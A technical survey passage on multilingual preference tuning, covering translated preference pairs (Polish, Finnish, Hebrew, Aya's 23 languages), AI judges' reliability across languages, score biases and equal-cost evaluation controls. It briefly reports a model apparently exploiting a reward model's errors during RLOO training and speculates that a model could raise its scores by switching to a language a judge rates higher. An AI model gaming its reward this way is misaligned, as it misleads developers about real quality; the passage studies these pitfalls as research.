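Early in its project, the PLLuM consortium translated several English preference datasets into Polish and had two large open models correct the translations. According to Kocoń and colleagues, only about 5% of the translated examples passed the human checks that followed. The rest had problems such as unnatural language or a meaning that differed from the original. The consortium ended up using a selection of the English originals alongside its own Polish pairs.

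By contrast, the Finnish team kept 84% of its pairs and the Basque team more than 95%. This is probably because neither team had people read the pairs one by one, since English is unlikely to translate so much better into Finnish or Basque than into Polish.

Translation itself can spoil some examples. Shmidman and colleagues left one instruction dataset in English because it contained demands such as answering in capitals, and Hebrew has no capital letters. They also removed translation requests, because translating a request to put an English sentence into Hebrew makes the sentence and its answer identical. In the Finnish instruction data, the translation step skipped blocks of code, which sometimes contained English comments. Zosa and colleagues think this is probably why the resulting model tended to mix English into its Finnish when asked for JSON or XML.

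Preference pairs have an additional weakness because translation can make their labels wrong. Suppose an annotator chose an English answer for its light tone. If translation makes that answer stilted but leaves the plainer one intact, the label now marks the worse answer as preferred. Someone would have to read both answers in the new language to notice the error.

Clumsy wording is less harmful when it appears in both answers, because it should mostly cancel out, as equal numbers of bold headings did in the experiment by Geng and colleagues. This may be why translated pairs can improve a model at all, but it also means they can't remove the model's translationese. ORPO offers less protection because it also trains the model to imitate the chosen answer.

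Checking every translated pair by hand isn't worth the time if the Polish rate is typical. A team that wants 10,000 good pairs would have to read 200,000, which would take about 6,700 hours at two minutes each. That is nearly four times as long as collecting three judgments on each of 10,000 new pairs in the worked budget. It makes more sense to have a native speaker read a random sample of 100 or 200 pairs. If most are bad, the English originals are the safer choice, and the Finnish results suggest that little is lost by using them.

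If people correct translations, the team should save both versions, because a machine translation and its corrected form make a preference pair in which a human has chosen the wording. *CAPO* (2025) uses existing collections of such corrections as training data in eight languages. It explains that the researchers turned to them because earlier multilingual preference datasets, including the one built by Dang, Kreutzer and their co-workers, had never been released. Rei and colleagues did something similar with professional linguists' edits of an earlier model's translations. These pairs supply the native judgement about phrasing that translated pairs lack, but they offer little guidance on how to answer a question because they come from translation work.

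### The Hebrew mixture

Dicta-LM 3.0 combines most of these approaches. Shmidman and colleagues sampled 150,000 English pairs from the nearly 300,000 in the preference data used for one of the Tülu 3 models. They then translated the sample into Hebrew with their own 24-billion-parameter base model, to make a dataset split evenly between the two languages. This should have produced 300,000 pairs, but the final dataset has 260,000, so some must have been dropped.

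Translated pairs come from other models and may not include the mistakes that a Hebrew model makes. For 15% of the dataset, the team therefore had its instruction-tuned model write a new answer to the prompt and used GPT-4o to judge whether it was better than the originally chosen answer. That is about 39,000 comparisons. Lambert puts the price of AI labeling at under $0.01 per item, so these labels would cost less than $400.

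The team then added a few thousand pairs aimed at particular behaviour. Some taught the model its own name, with a rejected answer that identified it as ChatGPT. Others targeted the language switching described earlier. The two answers in these pairs differ in language, which gives the model a training signal about language that the Finnish pairs lacked.

These targeted pairs seem to need very little training. The ordinary chat models were trained on the whole dataset once, while the versions that reason before answering skipped the general pairs and were trained for only 30 steps on the two targeted sets. A team whose model often answers in English could copy just this part of the recipe. The pairs are easy to generate, and anyone who can recognise the language can check them.

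Without scores from before and after DPO, the recipe is better evidence of what a well-equipped group considered worth doing than of what works.

### New answers in 23 languages

Generating answers directly in each language takes more effort than translating them. Dang and colleagues did this for 23 languages, starting from the instruction-tuned Aya 23 with 8 billion parameters. Two Cohere models answered each translated prompt. Command, which works mainly in English, answered in English, and the team translated its answer. Command R+, a stronger multilingual model, answered in the language of the prompt. Cohere's reward model then marked the better of the two. The team wanted translationese to end up in the rejected answers so that the model would learn to avoid it.

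The team trained on four mixtures of this data, with both DPO and the on-policy algorithm RLOO. GPT-4-Turbo compared the resulting models with the original Aya 23 on 200 test prompts in each language. The table gives wins and losses as percentages averaged over all 23 languages, and the rest are ties.

| Prompts in the training data | DPO wins | DPO losses | RLOO wins | RLOO losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
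| 50,000 in English | 43.3 | 40.6 | 46.4 | 38.9 |
| 50,000 across 5 languages | 43.8 | 39.1 | 54.4 | 35.8 |
| 50,000 across 23 languages | 47.0 | 37.1 | 54.0 | 38.0 |
| 230,000 across 23 languages | 50.2 | 39.0 | 53.4 | 37.0 |

English data alone helped only a little. With ties counted as half a win, DPO on English pairs had a win rate of 51.4% against the original model, and RLOO had 53.8%. The best result in the table was 59.3%, from RLOO on five languages.

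Spreading the same 50,000 prompts over more languages usually helped, and it required no extra prompts. With RLOO, five languages (English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese) gave nearly all of the benefit, but on a separate summarization test its win rate was higher with all 23 languages (70.7%) than with five (65.1%). DPO kept improving as languages and data increased, although its English win rate fell from 52.0% to 44.5% when the English prompts were cut from 50,000 to about 2,200, then rose to 57.5% in the largest mixture.

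Training on the five-language mixture also improved results in the 18 languages it left out. In those languages, RLOO won 54.9% of comparisons and lost 35.5%, as good as its average over all 23, while DPO won 43.3% and lost 39.5%. After English-only training, RLOO won 46.3% and lost 39.3% in the other 22 languages, and DPO won 42.9% and lost 40.9%. Preferences therefore transferred much better with a few varied languages and an on-policy method (RLOO) than with English-only data and DPO.

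But Aya 23 had already been pretrained and instruction-tuned in all 18 of these languages, so they were new only to the preference tuning. The result is encouraging for a team whose language a good multilingual model already covers. The Basque and Swahili results, which are much less encouraging, are a better guide for a language that the model barely covers.

More data didn't always help RLOO. When trained on 230,000 prompts, the model got noticeably worse after half a pass through the data. Dang and colleagues suspect that it had begun to exploit the reward model's errors, which may be more common in languages the reward model handles less well. A team using an on-policy method should save the model at regular intervals and test each version, because the last one may not be the best.

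The gains came with little loss on other tests. On a multilingual test of general knowledge, Aya 23 scored 48.2% before preference tuning, 48.5% after DPO and 48.0% after RLOO. On grade-school mathematics, its score fell by 0.5 points with DPO and 1.5 points with RLOO.

RLOO's advantage over DPO may not extend to every on-policy method. *CroCo* (2026), which studies preference tuning across languages using a model's own answers, also compares training on fixed answers with training on fresh ones, but uses DPO for both. Training on fresh answers did worse when a separate reward model scored them, although Cohere's reward model was also separate from Aya 23. Both findings can be right because the algorithms differ. A small team using DPO can reasonably start with fixed answers and avoid the extra infrastructure that fresh ones require.

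Many of the runs took up to five days on a server with eight H100 GPUs, or up to 960 GPU-hours each. Licensing is also an obstacle. Cohere's terms forbid training on its models' answers, so the team needed a special exception.

Rei and colleagues avoided the licence problem when they built Tower+. They generated answers to one set of prompts with six open models whose terms allow commercial use, and to another set with the model they were training. A reward model then picked the best and worst answer to each prompt. The team trained on these pairs with weighted preference optimization, a variant of DPO that gives more weight to answers the current model is likely to produce. They credit this stage with substantial gains in general chat, instruction following and translation. Ordinary DPO had improved translation little or not at all. The chat test covered English, German, Spanish, Chinese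 and Russian, so it doesn't show whether the method works as well in a smaller language.

### Whose preferences these are

No speaker of any of the 23 languages judged an answer in the Aya experiment. A reward model supplied the labels and GPT-4-Turbo compared the answers, so the win rates show only that GPT-4-Turbo rated the tuned model's answers better. Dang and colleagues cite earlier work in which such verdicts correlated strongly with human ones, including in multilingual tests, so it is reasonable to hope that people would agree, but this isn't evidence that Turkish or Vietnamese speakers do.

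The labels also contain less information than one might expect from 230,000 comparisons. The reward model ranked the translated answer lower in 91% of pairs, so a rule that always preferred Command R+ would have produced the same labels for those pairs. Aya 23 therefore learned mostly to write more like Command R+ and less like a translation of Command.

That may well be an improvement, since native speakers would probably also prefer most of the answers that Command R+ wrote directly in their language. But we can't tell from the pairs whether speakers like the fluency or the content, because the better-written answer also came from the stronger model. And preferences that vary between languages, such as how formally to address a stranger, would hardly affect the labels.

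To check the reward model, the team compared its rankings with GPT-4-Turbo's on further answers from the same two Cohere models. The rankings agreed 87.3% of the time on average, from 84.4% in Turkish to 91.0% in Portuguese. A shared preference for Command R+ could explain much of this agreement. If the reward model and GPT-4-Turbo each favoured Command R+ in 91% of those pairs, they would agree on $0.91^2 + 0.09^2$, or about 84%, even if their choices were otherwise unrelated. A harder test would use two answers from the same model, with a native speaker's choice as the standard.

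Reward models can also overrate answers from the model family they were built on. Rei and colleagues found that reward models built on Google's Gemma 2 tended to overrate Gemma 2's answers, so they chose one built on Llama 3, which showed no such bias towards Llama. A team that collects answers from several models can check for this by counting how often each model wins. If one wins far more often than it does when native speakers judge a small sample, the labels reflect the reward model's preferences more than the speakers'.

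### Making a few pairs go further

Two methods from 2026 try to get more out of a small number of pairs in the target language. The ranking method in *Language Chain in Alignment* uses the English original of each translated pair as a guide. For a prompt in Swahili, say, it puts four answers in a fixed order:

1. the chosen answer in Swahili
2. the chosen answer in English
3. the rejected answer in Swahili
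4. the rejected answer in English

Four answers make six pairs, and the method applies the DPO loss to each of them, with a weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rank}} = \sum_{i \text{ above } j} \Delta_{ij}\,\big[-\log \sigma\big(\beta s(y_i) - \beta s(y_j)\big)\big]$$

Here $s(y)$ is the same shift in log-probability as in ordinary DPO, and the weight $\Delta_{ij}$ is larger for pairs whose order matters more to the overall ranking. A further term trains the model to imitate the top answer. Some of the six comparisons train the model to give better answers, and others train it to stay in Swahili. When Lee and colleagues made all the weights equal, results dropped noticeably and the model drifted back towards English.

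The table shows each model's win rate against its instruction-tuned version, first with ordinary DPO and then with the ranking method. Both methods used the same translated and English pairs for training.

| Language | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 58.5% / 64.3% | 60.4% / 62.4% | 56.1% / 63.1% |
| Indonesian | 58.9% / 64.5% | 60.4% / 68.4% | 58.5% / 68.2% |
| Korean | 55.4% / 64.0% | 66.0% / 68.8% | 52.9% / 63.7% |
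| Swahili | 38.1% / 43.7% | 47.0% / 62.2% | 27.3% / 52.0% |
| Bengali | 35.7% / 36.8% | 36.9% / 55.7% | 24.6% / 48.6% |

The ranking method beat DPO in all 15 cases. Llama 3 got worse with DPO in both Swahili and Bengali but clearly improved with the ranking method. Llama 2 still got worse in both languages, and Mistral stayed about the same. English pairs can only partly make up for a model's weak knowledge of a language.

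The order of the four answers is also debatable, because it puts a good English answer above a poor Swahili one, and someone who reads only Swahili would surely disagree. GPT-5 both translated the training pairs and judged the results, so it may have scored its own phrasing higher. The method needs more computation per step than DPO because it processes four answers at once. Still, a team that has translated English pairs already has all four answers, so it can try the method without new data.

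Meta-learning takes a different approach and prepares a model to learn quickly from a small dataset. Lin and colleagues applied it to both DPO and reward models. During preparation, the model makes a trial update on some pairs in one language, say Italian, and the algorithm measures its loss on other Italian pairs. After repeating this for several languages, the algorithm changes the starting model so that such trial updates lead to lower losses. In symbols, it minimises

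$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(\omega - \alpha \nabla \mathcal{L}(\omega;\tau);\,\tau\big)\Big]$$

where $\omega$ stands for the model's parameters, $\tau$ for a language and $\alpha$ for the size of the trial update. If $\alpha$ is 0, this becomes ordinary training on several languages at once, which served as one of the comparisons. After the preparation, the model trains on pairs in the target language in the usual way.

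With only 100 pairs in the target language, the method improved win rates by up to 33.4% over the alternatives. The choice of languages used in the preparation mattered little. When the target was French, preparing with four Romance languages worked no better than preparing with Vietnamese, Indonesian, Arabic and Hindi. This is encouraging for languages without close relatives, but most models already handle French well, so the result may not extend to languages they handle poorly.

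The advantage shrinks as target-language data increase. These are the win rates for BLOOM, a multilingual model from 2022 with 7.1 billion parameters:

| Target language | Pairs | Meta-learning, then DPO | Ordinary multilingual training, then DPO | DPO only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 8,000 | 65.2% | 56.9% | 64.9% |
| French | 40,000 | 71.4% | 73.7% | 67.4% |
| Catalan | 8,000 | 66.8% | 63.9% | 59.5% |
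| Catalan | 40,000 | 68.2% | 71.1% | 68.2% |
| Romanian | 8,000 | 64.5% | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| Romanian | 40,000 | 67.3% | 69.6% | 65.3% |

At 40,000 pairs, ordinary multilingual training was ahead of meta-learning in all three languages. Meta-learning still had the advantage on a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, but few teams would want to deploy a model that small. We can't infer much from either model about how a strong multilingual model of 2026 would respond.

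The win rates are also more flattering than those in the other experiments because they compare each model with its untrained starting point, and the judge was a reward model trained on the same preference dataset. Much of that data came from Okapi, so for those pairs success again meant matching ChatGPT's ranking of answers translated into English. A team could run a better test for about $440 in pay by collecting three judgments from native speakers on each of 100 pairs, which would take 17.5 hours at the pace assumed in the worked budget.

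## Replacing annotators with AI judges

An AI judge can assess the answers a team's own model has just written in its users' language, whereas translated preference pairs contain judgments about someone else's answers. It also costs a small fraction of what native speakers would charge. Its judgments are only worth training on if it understands the language well enough, but the most detailed test, in Norwegian, suggests that it doesn't have to write the language well.

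### From criteria to a training signal

A team starts by writing criteria for the AI judge, much like the guidelines it would give human annotators. Its instruction-tuned model then answers each prompt several times, and the judge either scores each answer separately or compares two. For DPO, the team pairs a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the team can use the scores directly, without a reward model.

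Samuel and colleagues' instructions for their Norwegian judge are a useful template. The judge works in English. It summarises the request, analyses the reference answer and then the new answer, and gives a score out of 10. The instructions include ten worked examples with scores. If the judge's output contains no readable score, the new answer gets a 3.

A raw score is hard to use because some prompts are easier than others. The Norwegian team therefore turned scores into advantages, which measure each answer against the other answers to the same prompt:

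$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$ in a group of eight, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores are spread. In this invented group, the mean is 6 and the sample standard deviation is 2:

| Answers | Score | Difference from the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One very good answer | 9 | +3 | +1.5 |
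| Two good answers | 7 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Three average answers | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| One weak answer | 5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| One answer in English | 2 | −4 | −2 |

As in RLOO, a positive advantage makes an answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The English answer gets the largest update, which makes it less likely, so a model that sometimes answers in English soon stops doing so.

Adding a point to all eight scores changes none of the advantages, so a judge that scores every answer too high by the same amount does no harm. Dividing by the standard deviation is riskier because it magnifies small differences. If seven answers score 7 and one scores 8, the 8 gets an advantage of about 2.5, more than the answer that scored 9 in the table. The extra point may be chance, since the judge also picks its tokens partly at random. A team can reduce this problem by scoring each answer twice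 and averaging, or by skipping groups whose scores hardly differ.

### The Norwegian experiment

Each training step used 128 translated prompts with eight answers to each, so the judge scored 1,024 answers per step. The trained model's fluency had settled by step 75, after 76,800 scores. At 3.5 minutes per answer, people would have needed almost 4,500 hours to do the same scoring, and training would have paused at every step until they finished. On-policy training at this scale is only practical with an automatic judge or a reward model.

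The judge was Mistral Nemo 12B, a multilingual chat model. NorMistral started from the same base model and was then pretrained further on Norwegian, so it couldn't have got its fluency from a judge with better Norwegian. Native speakers preferred the on-policy model's fluency to the judge's in 91.8% of comparisons, with ties counted as half a win. The version instruction-tuned on translated answers also beat the judge, with 87.5%. Most of the lead over Mistral Nemo must therefore come from the Norwegian pretraining, and the on-policy model's 67.5% win rate over the version trained on translated answers better measures what on-policy training contributed.

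A judge with poor Norwegian can still train a fluent model because the model is trained only on its own answers, not on the judge's wording. The judge selects which answers to reinforce. Recognising a correct and concise answer is also easier than writing one.

To test whether this was specific to one judge, Samuel and colleagues repeated the training with eight judges. This time they measured fluency with an automatic scorer, trained to rate corrected sentences above language learners' originals, and original Norwegian sentences above versions translated into English and back. Where the native speakers had preferred one answer to another, the scorer matched their consensus in 85.5% of cases, compared with 83.2% for individual annotators.

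| Judge | Norwegian reading test | Judge's fluency | Trained model's fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 87.5 | 67.0 | 92.2 |
| Mistral Large 123B | 90.0 | 83.4 | 94.2 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 91.3 | 70.9 | 92.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.4 | 62.8 | 92.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.7 | 84.2 | 93.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 89.6 | 39.0 | 93.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 91.7 | 43.2 | 93.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 92.0 | 50.7 | 92.9 |

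The last two columns have almost no linear relationship (correlation 0.067). The narrow range of the last column is even more informative, since all eight trained models scored between 92.1 and 94.2 although the judges' fluency ranged from 39.0 to 84.2. However, the scorer was built on NorMistral itself, so it may favour that model's phrasing.

Translated answers lowered fluency more than a poor judge did. When the initial examples were in English, the final model scored 94.2 for fluency, compared with 91.0 when the same examples were machine-translated. Extra passes through the English examples also lowered the score slightly, to 92.8 after four. Among models instruction-tuned on translated answers without on-policy training, fluency ranged from 68.2 to 85.7, depending on which of five translation systems was used.

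### What the Norwegian result leaves open

The native speakers judged only fluency. The study assessed other qualities with automatic tests of reading comprehension, rewriting and summarising. For rewriting and summarising, Llama 3.3 70B compared each model's output with that of a small Llama model. Samuel and colleagues plot the trained model's results on these two tests as a curve but give no figures in the text.

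The paper's sample answers are more informative. When asked to describe Eurovision, the model replied in English before on-policy training. After 25 steps it answered in Norwegian, though not very helpfully. The answers improved until about step 75, with no further visible change by step 100. The answer at step 100 was in fluent Norwegian but wrongly described a single semi-final, when the contest has two.

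The judge also received a human-written English answer with each prompt. Both the prompts and these answers came from No Robots, an English dataset. The judge could check facts against the English answer and needed only enough Norwegian to tell whether the new answer matched. Every variation in the study kept this reference. Other teams can use the same dataset, but it won't contain reference answers about Norwegian tenancy law or a Basque festival.

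All eight judges scored high on the Norwegian reading test, between 86.4 and 92.0. The experiment therefore shows that a judge doesn't need to produce fluent Norwegian, but it didn't test judges with poor comprehension. As with any on-policy training, the judge could only reinforce good phrasing that NorMistral already produced.

### Letting the model judge itself

Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), who were building the SeaLLMs family of chat models for Southeast Asian languages, had a practical reason to avoid an outside judge. ChatGPT's tokenizer split some of the scripts into very short pieces, so prompts needed more tokens. This made them more expensive, since model suppliers charge by the token, and could make them too long for the model's input. The table shows how many tokens a text needed for every token in its English equivalent.

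| Language | ChatGPT's tokenizer | SeaLLM's own tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 17.1 | 1.9 |
| Khmer | 15.6 | 2.7 |
| Lao | 13.3 | 2.1 |
| Thai | 9.1 | 1.9 |
| Indonesian | 2.0 | 1.4 |

The team therefore had its instruction-tuned model choose between two of its own answers, using human-written criteria. They showed the model each pair twice, in opposite orders, discarded the pairs where its choice changed, and ran DPO on the rest. Nguyen and colleagues say this step significantly improved the model as an assistant.

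Cost is now a weaker argument for self-judging. If an AI label costs one cent in English and 17 times as much in Burmese, 10,000 Burmese labels cost $1,700, still far less than the human judgments in the worked budget. Newer tokenizers with larger vocabularies also narrow the gap with English. The later SeaLLM-7B-v2.5 kept the tokenizer of its base model, Google's Gemma, because that tokenizer's vocabulary was already large enough.

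Judging each pair in both orders and keeping only consistent verdicts removes the effect of a preference for the first or second answer, but it doesn't remove all guesses. A judge that guesses at random will pick the same answer twice in half of the pairs, and half of those labels will be wrong. If the judge is right 70% of the time and its mistakes are independent, 58% of pairs are kept and about 84% of their labels are right. The filter doesn't remove consistent mistakes, such as preferring the longer answer.

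Small models may well be guessing when they label preferences. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) had models of several sizes label three standard preference datasets. Models with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters matched the existing labels about half the time, no better than chance. A 14-billion-parameter model reached 89.9% on one dataset and 71.2% on another, but only 47.2% on the third, HH-RLHF, where human annotators agree only about 63% of the time. A model of SeaLLM's size might therefore label clear-cut pairs well but be useless on matters of taste.

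The Irish project Qomhrá avoided judging by having a model write a good answer and a bad one to each prompt, then having native speakers check the pairs. The speakers only have to confirm a label chosen in advance, which should be quicker than weighing two similar answers. But a model told to write badly may not make the same mistakes as the team's own model. Such pairs suit a team whose model is still too weak to produce good answers, but once it sometimes does, on-policy training is a better fit.

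### Reliability by language

Teams that use an outside judge need to know how its accuracy varies by language. Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) built the standard test, *M-RewardBench*. They machine-translated a set of English prompts, each with a known better and worse answer, into 23 languages and had people check the translations. They then counted how often each judge picked the better answer, which random guessing would do 50% of the time.

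| Judge | Type | Average | Weakest language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Prompted chat model | 83.5% | 81.9% (Persian) |
| GPT-4o | Prompted chat model | 81.1% | 79.2% (Korean) |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prompted chat model | 76.6% | 74.3% (Korean) |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | Reward model | 76.2% | 64.0% (Hebrew) |
| BTRM Qwen 2 7B | Reward model | 70.5% | 60.5% (Greek) |
| Tülu 2 13B DPO | DPO-trained model used as a scorer | 68.1% | 57.5% (Persian) |

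Chat models prompted to act as judges performed an average of 3% worse in the other languages than in English, while reward models and DPO-trained scorers performed more than 8% worse. On ordinary chat prompts, the Llama reward model dropped by 20.8 points and GPT-4 Turbo by 1.6. A prompted judge is therefore a better starting point than a reward model trained mainly on English. *mR3* (2025), a paper on multilingual judges that reason before scoring, likewise reports that reward models remain weaker outside English. It also reports that many models struggle to reason coherently in smaller languages, which supports the Norwegian team's choice to have the judge reason in English.

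These figures probably overstate how well a judge would work in a smaller language. None of the 23 languages is low-resource, according to *Lost in Translation* (2026), which adds Kazakh and Bengali and extends the test to judges of images and text. The test also uses translations for both answers in each pair, so it doesn't measure whether a judge can tell natural wording from translationese.

Another approach is to give a judge the same content in several languages and see whether its verdict changes. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) gave five judges parallel translations of correct answers, covering 25 languages. Agreement across languages, corrected for chance, averaged about 0.3. On mathematics questions, the agreement between one judge's verdicts in Telugu and English was 0.002, essentially no better than chance.

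The average understates how consistent the judges were across languages. When almost every verdict is "correct", chance alone produces very high agreement, so a few errors can greatly lower the chance-corrected figure. On one reading test, GPT-3.5 was right 97.7% of the time, yet its chance-corrected agreement was only 0.14, which works out to the same verdict in about 96% of comparisons between two languages. But on the mathematics questions, Llama 3.3 was right 64.3% of the time and gave the same verdict in only about 59% of such comparisons, barely more than chance. A model should not be used to grade answers to a problem in a language in which it can't solve that problem itself.

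Some remedies are easy to apply. With a general scoring guide, asking GPT-4o to explain its grade raised its consistency on the reading test from 0.25 to 0.32. A majority vote of three open models was also more consistent than the least consistent of the three in eight of ten settings. Voting across languages is less promising. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), combining verdicts on different language versions of the same item raised accuracy by about a point on four datasets but lowered it by about 10 and 17 points on the other two.

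### Judges compared with native speakers

For a team that wants natural-sounding answers, the most relevant evidence is *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025). Native speakers of 47 language varieties rated the fluency, tone, local tone and local facts of answers that models had written directly in each variety. The researchers then tested whether AI judges agreed with the native speakers on which answer in each pair was better, or that the two were tied.

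The best untrained judge, GPT-4.1, matched the people 59.2% of the time when it was given both answers together, but only 41.7% when it scored them separately. Every other judge tested also did much better when given both. The Norwegian judge scored answers one at a time, but its reference answer may have given it a similar point of comparison. A team without reference answers should probably have the judge compare answers directly. This costs more, because eight answers make 28 pairs, but judging only a random sample of the pairs would reduce the cost.

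Local facts were the hardest of the four qualities, and training the judge barely helped with them. Results also varied widely by language. A small judge trained on the native speakers' ratings agreed with the speakers on 82.1% of pairs in Turkish but only 37.9% in Bangladeshi Bengali. Each variety had fewer than 40 test pairs on average, so either figure could be off by 12 points or more, but sampling error can't explain the whole gap.

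Whitehouse and colleagues also used this judge to train a small Qwen model on-policy, then had people evaluate the result, which is rare for AI-judged training. Native speakers of ten widely used languages preferred the trained model to its starting version in 55.7% of comparisons and the starting version in 35.2%, a win rate of about 60% with ties counted as half a win. A larger AI judge, comparing the models in the same ten languages, gave a win rate of 80%, greatly overstating the gain. Whitehouse and colleagues suspect that AI judges reward a caricature of native style. This is a particular risk when similar judges are used for both training and evaluation.

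### Higher scores in smaller languages

Judges can also rank answers well but score the same content differently depending on its language. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026), four prompted judges and four reward models scored identical content in 23 languages. The prompted judges' average scores differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points across languages on a scale of 1 to 5. Hindi and Hebrew scored highest, while Italian, French and Spanish were near the bottom. Among reward models, languages with a smaller share of web pages tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of −0.81. The pattern persisted in newer judges, and for Qwen3-32B the gap reached 1.28 points on one set of prompts.

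Accuracy tests like M-RewardBench can't detect whether a judge scores some languages more generously than others, because raising both responses' scores equally doesn't change which one wins. Zhou and colleagues found that judges tend to give higher scores to text that is less predictable to them, but this didn't fully explain the differences between languages.

For preference tuning in one language, much of the bias cancels out because it raises all eight scores in a group and leaves the advantages unchanged. If a group contains answers in different languages, though, a model could raise its score just by switching to a language that the judge scores higher. The Norwegian instructions capped the score of English answers, but a judge might fail to detect an answer in Danish. Mistral Nemo answered the Eurovision prompt in Danish, which was reasonable because the prompt is the same in both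 languages. Running language identification on every answer before scoring it would catch most such cases, though closely related languages like these are hard to tell apart.

The bias matters more when a team uses absolute scores. If the team keeps every answer that scores above 4 as training data in several languages, it will keep more weak answers in the smaller languages.

### A small set of human judgments

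Published accuracy figures can't establish whether a particular judge is good enough for a particular language, especially since most of the judges in these studies date from 2024 and 2025. Today's best models would probably do better, but a team can measure how accurate its own judge is in the language it needs. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 studies and finds that people often skip this check where it matters most. Of these, 23 compared the judge with human or other trusted labels in at least one language, but in some cases that language was English. Three studies used judges in low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yoruba, without any such check.

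Having three native speakers judge each of 200 pairs takes 35 hours at the pace assumed in the worked budget and costs $875 in pay. If the AI judge matches the majority on 75% of the pairs, the margin of error is about six percentage points. The pairs should come from the team's own model, and some should contrast two correct answers, one clumsy and one natural. If the AI judge fails only on those, the team can still use it to judge content in on-policy training and rely on pretraining for fluency, as in Norway.

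The judge's agreement with the majority should be compared with that of individual speakers, because 75% is poor if speakers match the majority 95% of the time but good if they match it 78% of the time. For a fair comparison, the majority used to assess each speaker should exclude that speaker's own verdict. It also helps to break down the errors by type of prompt, because a judge that does well overall may still be at chance on local facts. The team could then send only those prompts to people.

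The same judgments can improve the AI judge. The simplest way is to use half of them to compare several judges and versions of the instructions, then test the best combination on the other half. Some of the pairs can also be included in the instructions as worked examples. *Relic* (2025) develops this approach for reward models in low-resource Indian languages.

With more pairs, a team can train the judge itself. Whitehouse and colleagues trained Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, on about 4,400 pairs, or about 95 for each of 47 language varieties. Its agreement with native speakers rose from 56.3% to 62.6%, higher than GPT-4.1's. Training a smaller judge on only the English pairs made it worse across the 47 varieties. The seed judgments therefore have to include other languages, preferably the one the team is working on.

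Galatolo and Beloucif propose a method for models that are too small to judge reliably. They feed each answer from up to 500 human-labelled pairs into the model and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They then train a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to separate the chosen answers from the rejected ones:

$$f(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations for an answer, $w$ and $b$ are learned from the labelled pairs, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The probe then labels up to 50,000 new pairs by picking the answer with the higher value, and DPO or a similar method trains on these pairs. On the three datasets where a 0.6-billion-parameter model had judged no better than chance, the probe on the same model was right 57.7%, 75.3% and 62.1% of the time.

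Galatolo and Beloucif report that this method consistently beat training directly on the 500 labelled pairs. But another AI model judged the results, and the main experiments used standard datasets rather than data in smaller languages. The probe was 65% to 69% accurate in seven larger languages, including German, Russian and Japanese. The method is less useful to a team with a capable judge, since the 14-billion-parameter model labelled one of the datasets far more accurately when prompted directly.

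Their work also gives a reason to collect native judgments even when a strong AI judge is available. They applied the probe to PRISM, a dataset that records where each annotator lives. In the pretrained model they examined, chosen and rejected answers produced clearly different activations on average, but in the finished chat version the difference was much smaller or absent. If this holds more widely, preference tuning on mainstream data makes a model less sensitive to what other groups prefer, and an AI judge may miss the preferences a team wants to teach. A seed set from a few dozen speakers of different ages and regions would show where the judge misses them.

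## Testing whether preference tuning helped

A preference-tuned model can beat its predecessor for reasons unrelated to preferences. It has trained on more data, the judge may like long answers, or the test prompts may happen to suit it. A fair test compares three models that share one instruction-tuned checkpoint:

- The starting model is the checkpoint itself.
- The preference-tuned model is the checkpoint after DPO or RLHF.
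- The control model is the checkpoint after extra instruction tuning that cost as much as the preference tuning.

All three models should answer the same new prompts under the same settings, including the limit on answer length. Dang and colleagues capped answers at 512 tokens, and a cap like this cuts off more answers from a model that has become wordier. The team also needs about 50 separate prompts for choosing $\beta$ and the best checkpoint. If it uses the test prompts for this, it will partly be picking what happened to score well on them, and the measured gain will be too large.

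### The equal-cost control

Without the control model, a team can tell that its model improved, but not whether more example answers would have improved it as much. In the Finnish project, more examples might have worked as well. Zosa and colleagues report that their model followed 28.60% of Finnish instructions after training on a fifth of the Finnish examples, 32.95% with three-fifths and 34.48% with all of them, so the score was still rising when the examples ran out. DPO on English and Finnish pairs then added 3.3 points. But the model had scored 32.69% with only a tenth of the examples, so scores also seem to vary by several points between training runs.

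The Finnish, Basque and 23-language studies lack such a control. The Norwegian study comes closest, because Samuel and colleagues trained their on-policy and translated-answer models from the same checkpoint and dataset. But native speakers never compared either model with the checkpoint, and the two methods differed in cost.

The best evidence comparing instruction tuning and preference tuning at equal budgets is in English. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, divided budgets of up to 20,000 examples between the two methods on four tasks. Below 1,000 examples, instruction tuning alone did best. With larger budgets, a mixture did best, usually one with more preference pairs than example answers. On three of the tasks, training on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them for instruction tuning, worked as well as training on 20,000, three-quarters of them for instruction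 tuning. The models had under 10 billion parameters and started with pretraining only, so the thresholds may differ for a team that already has an instruction-tuned model.

The definition of equal cost depends on where the preference pairs come from. The first two rows of the table assume 3.5 minutes per judgment and 15 minutes per written answer, as in the worked budget.

| Preference data | Instruction tuning of about equal cost |
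|---|---|
| 1,000 pairs, one native judgment each (58 hours) | 233 written answers |
| 1,000 pairs, three native judgments each (175 hours) | 700 written answers |
| 6,000 translated pairs | Up to 12,000 translated example answers |
| Pairs of the model's own answers, labelled by an AI judge | The chosen answers, used as examples |

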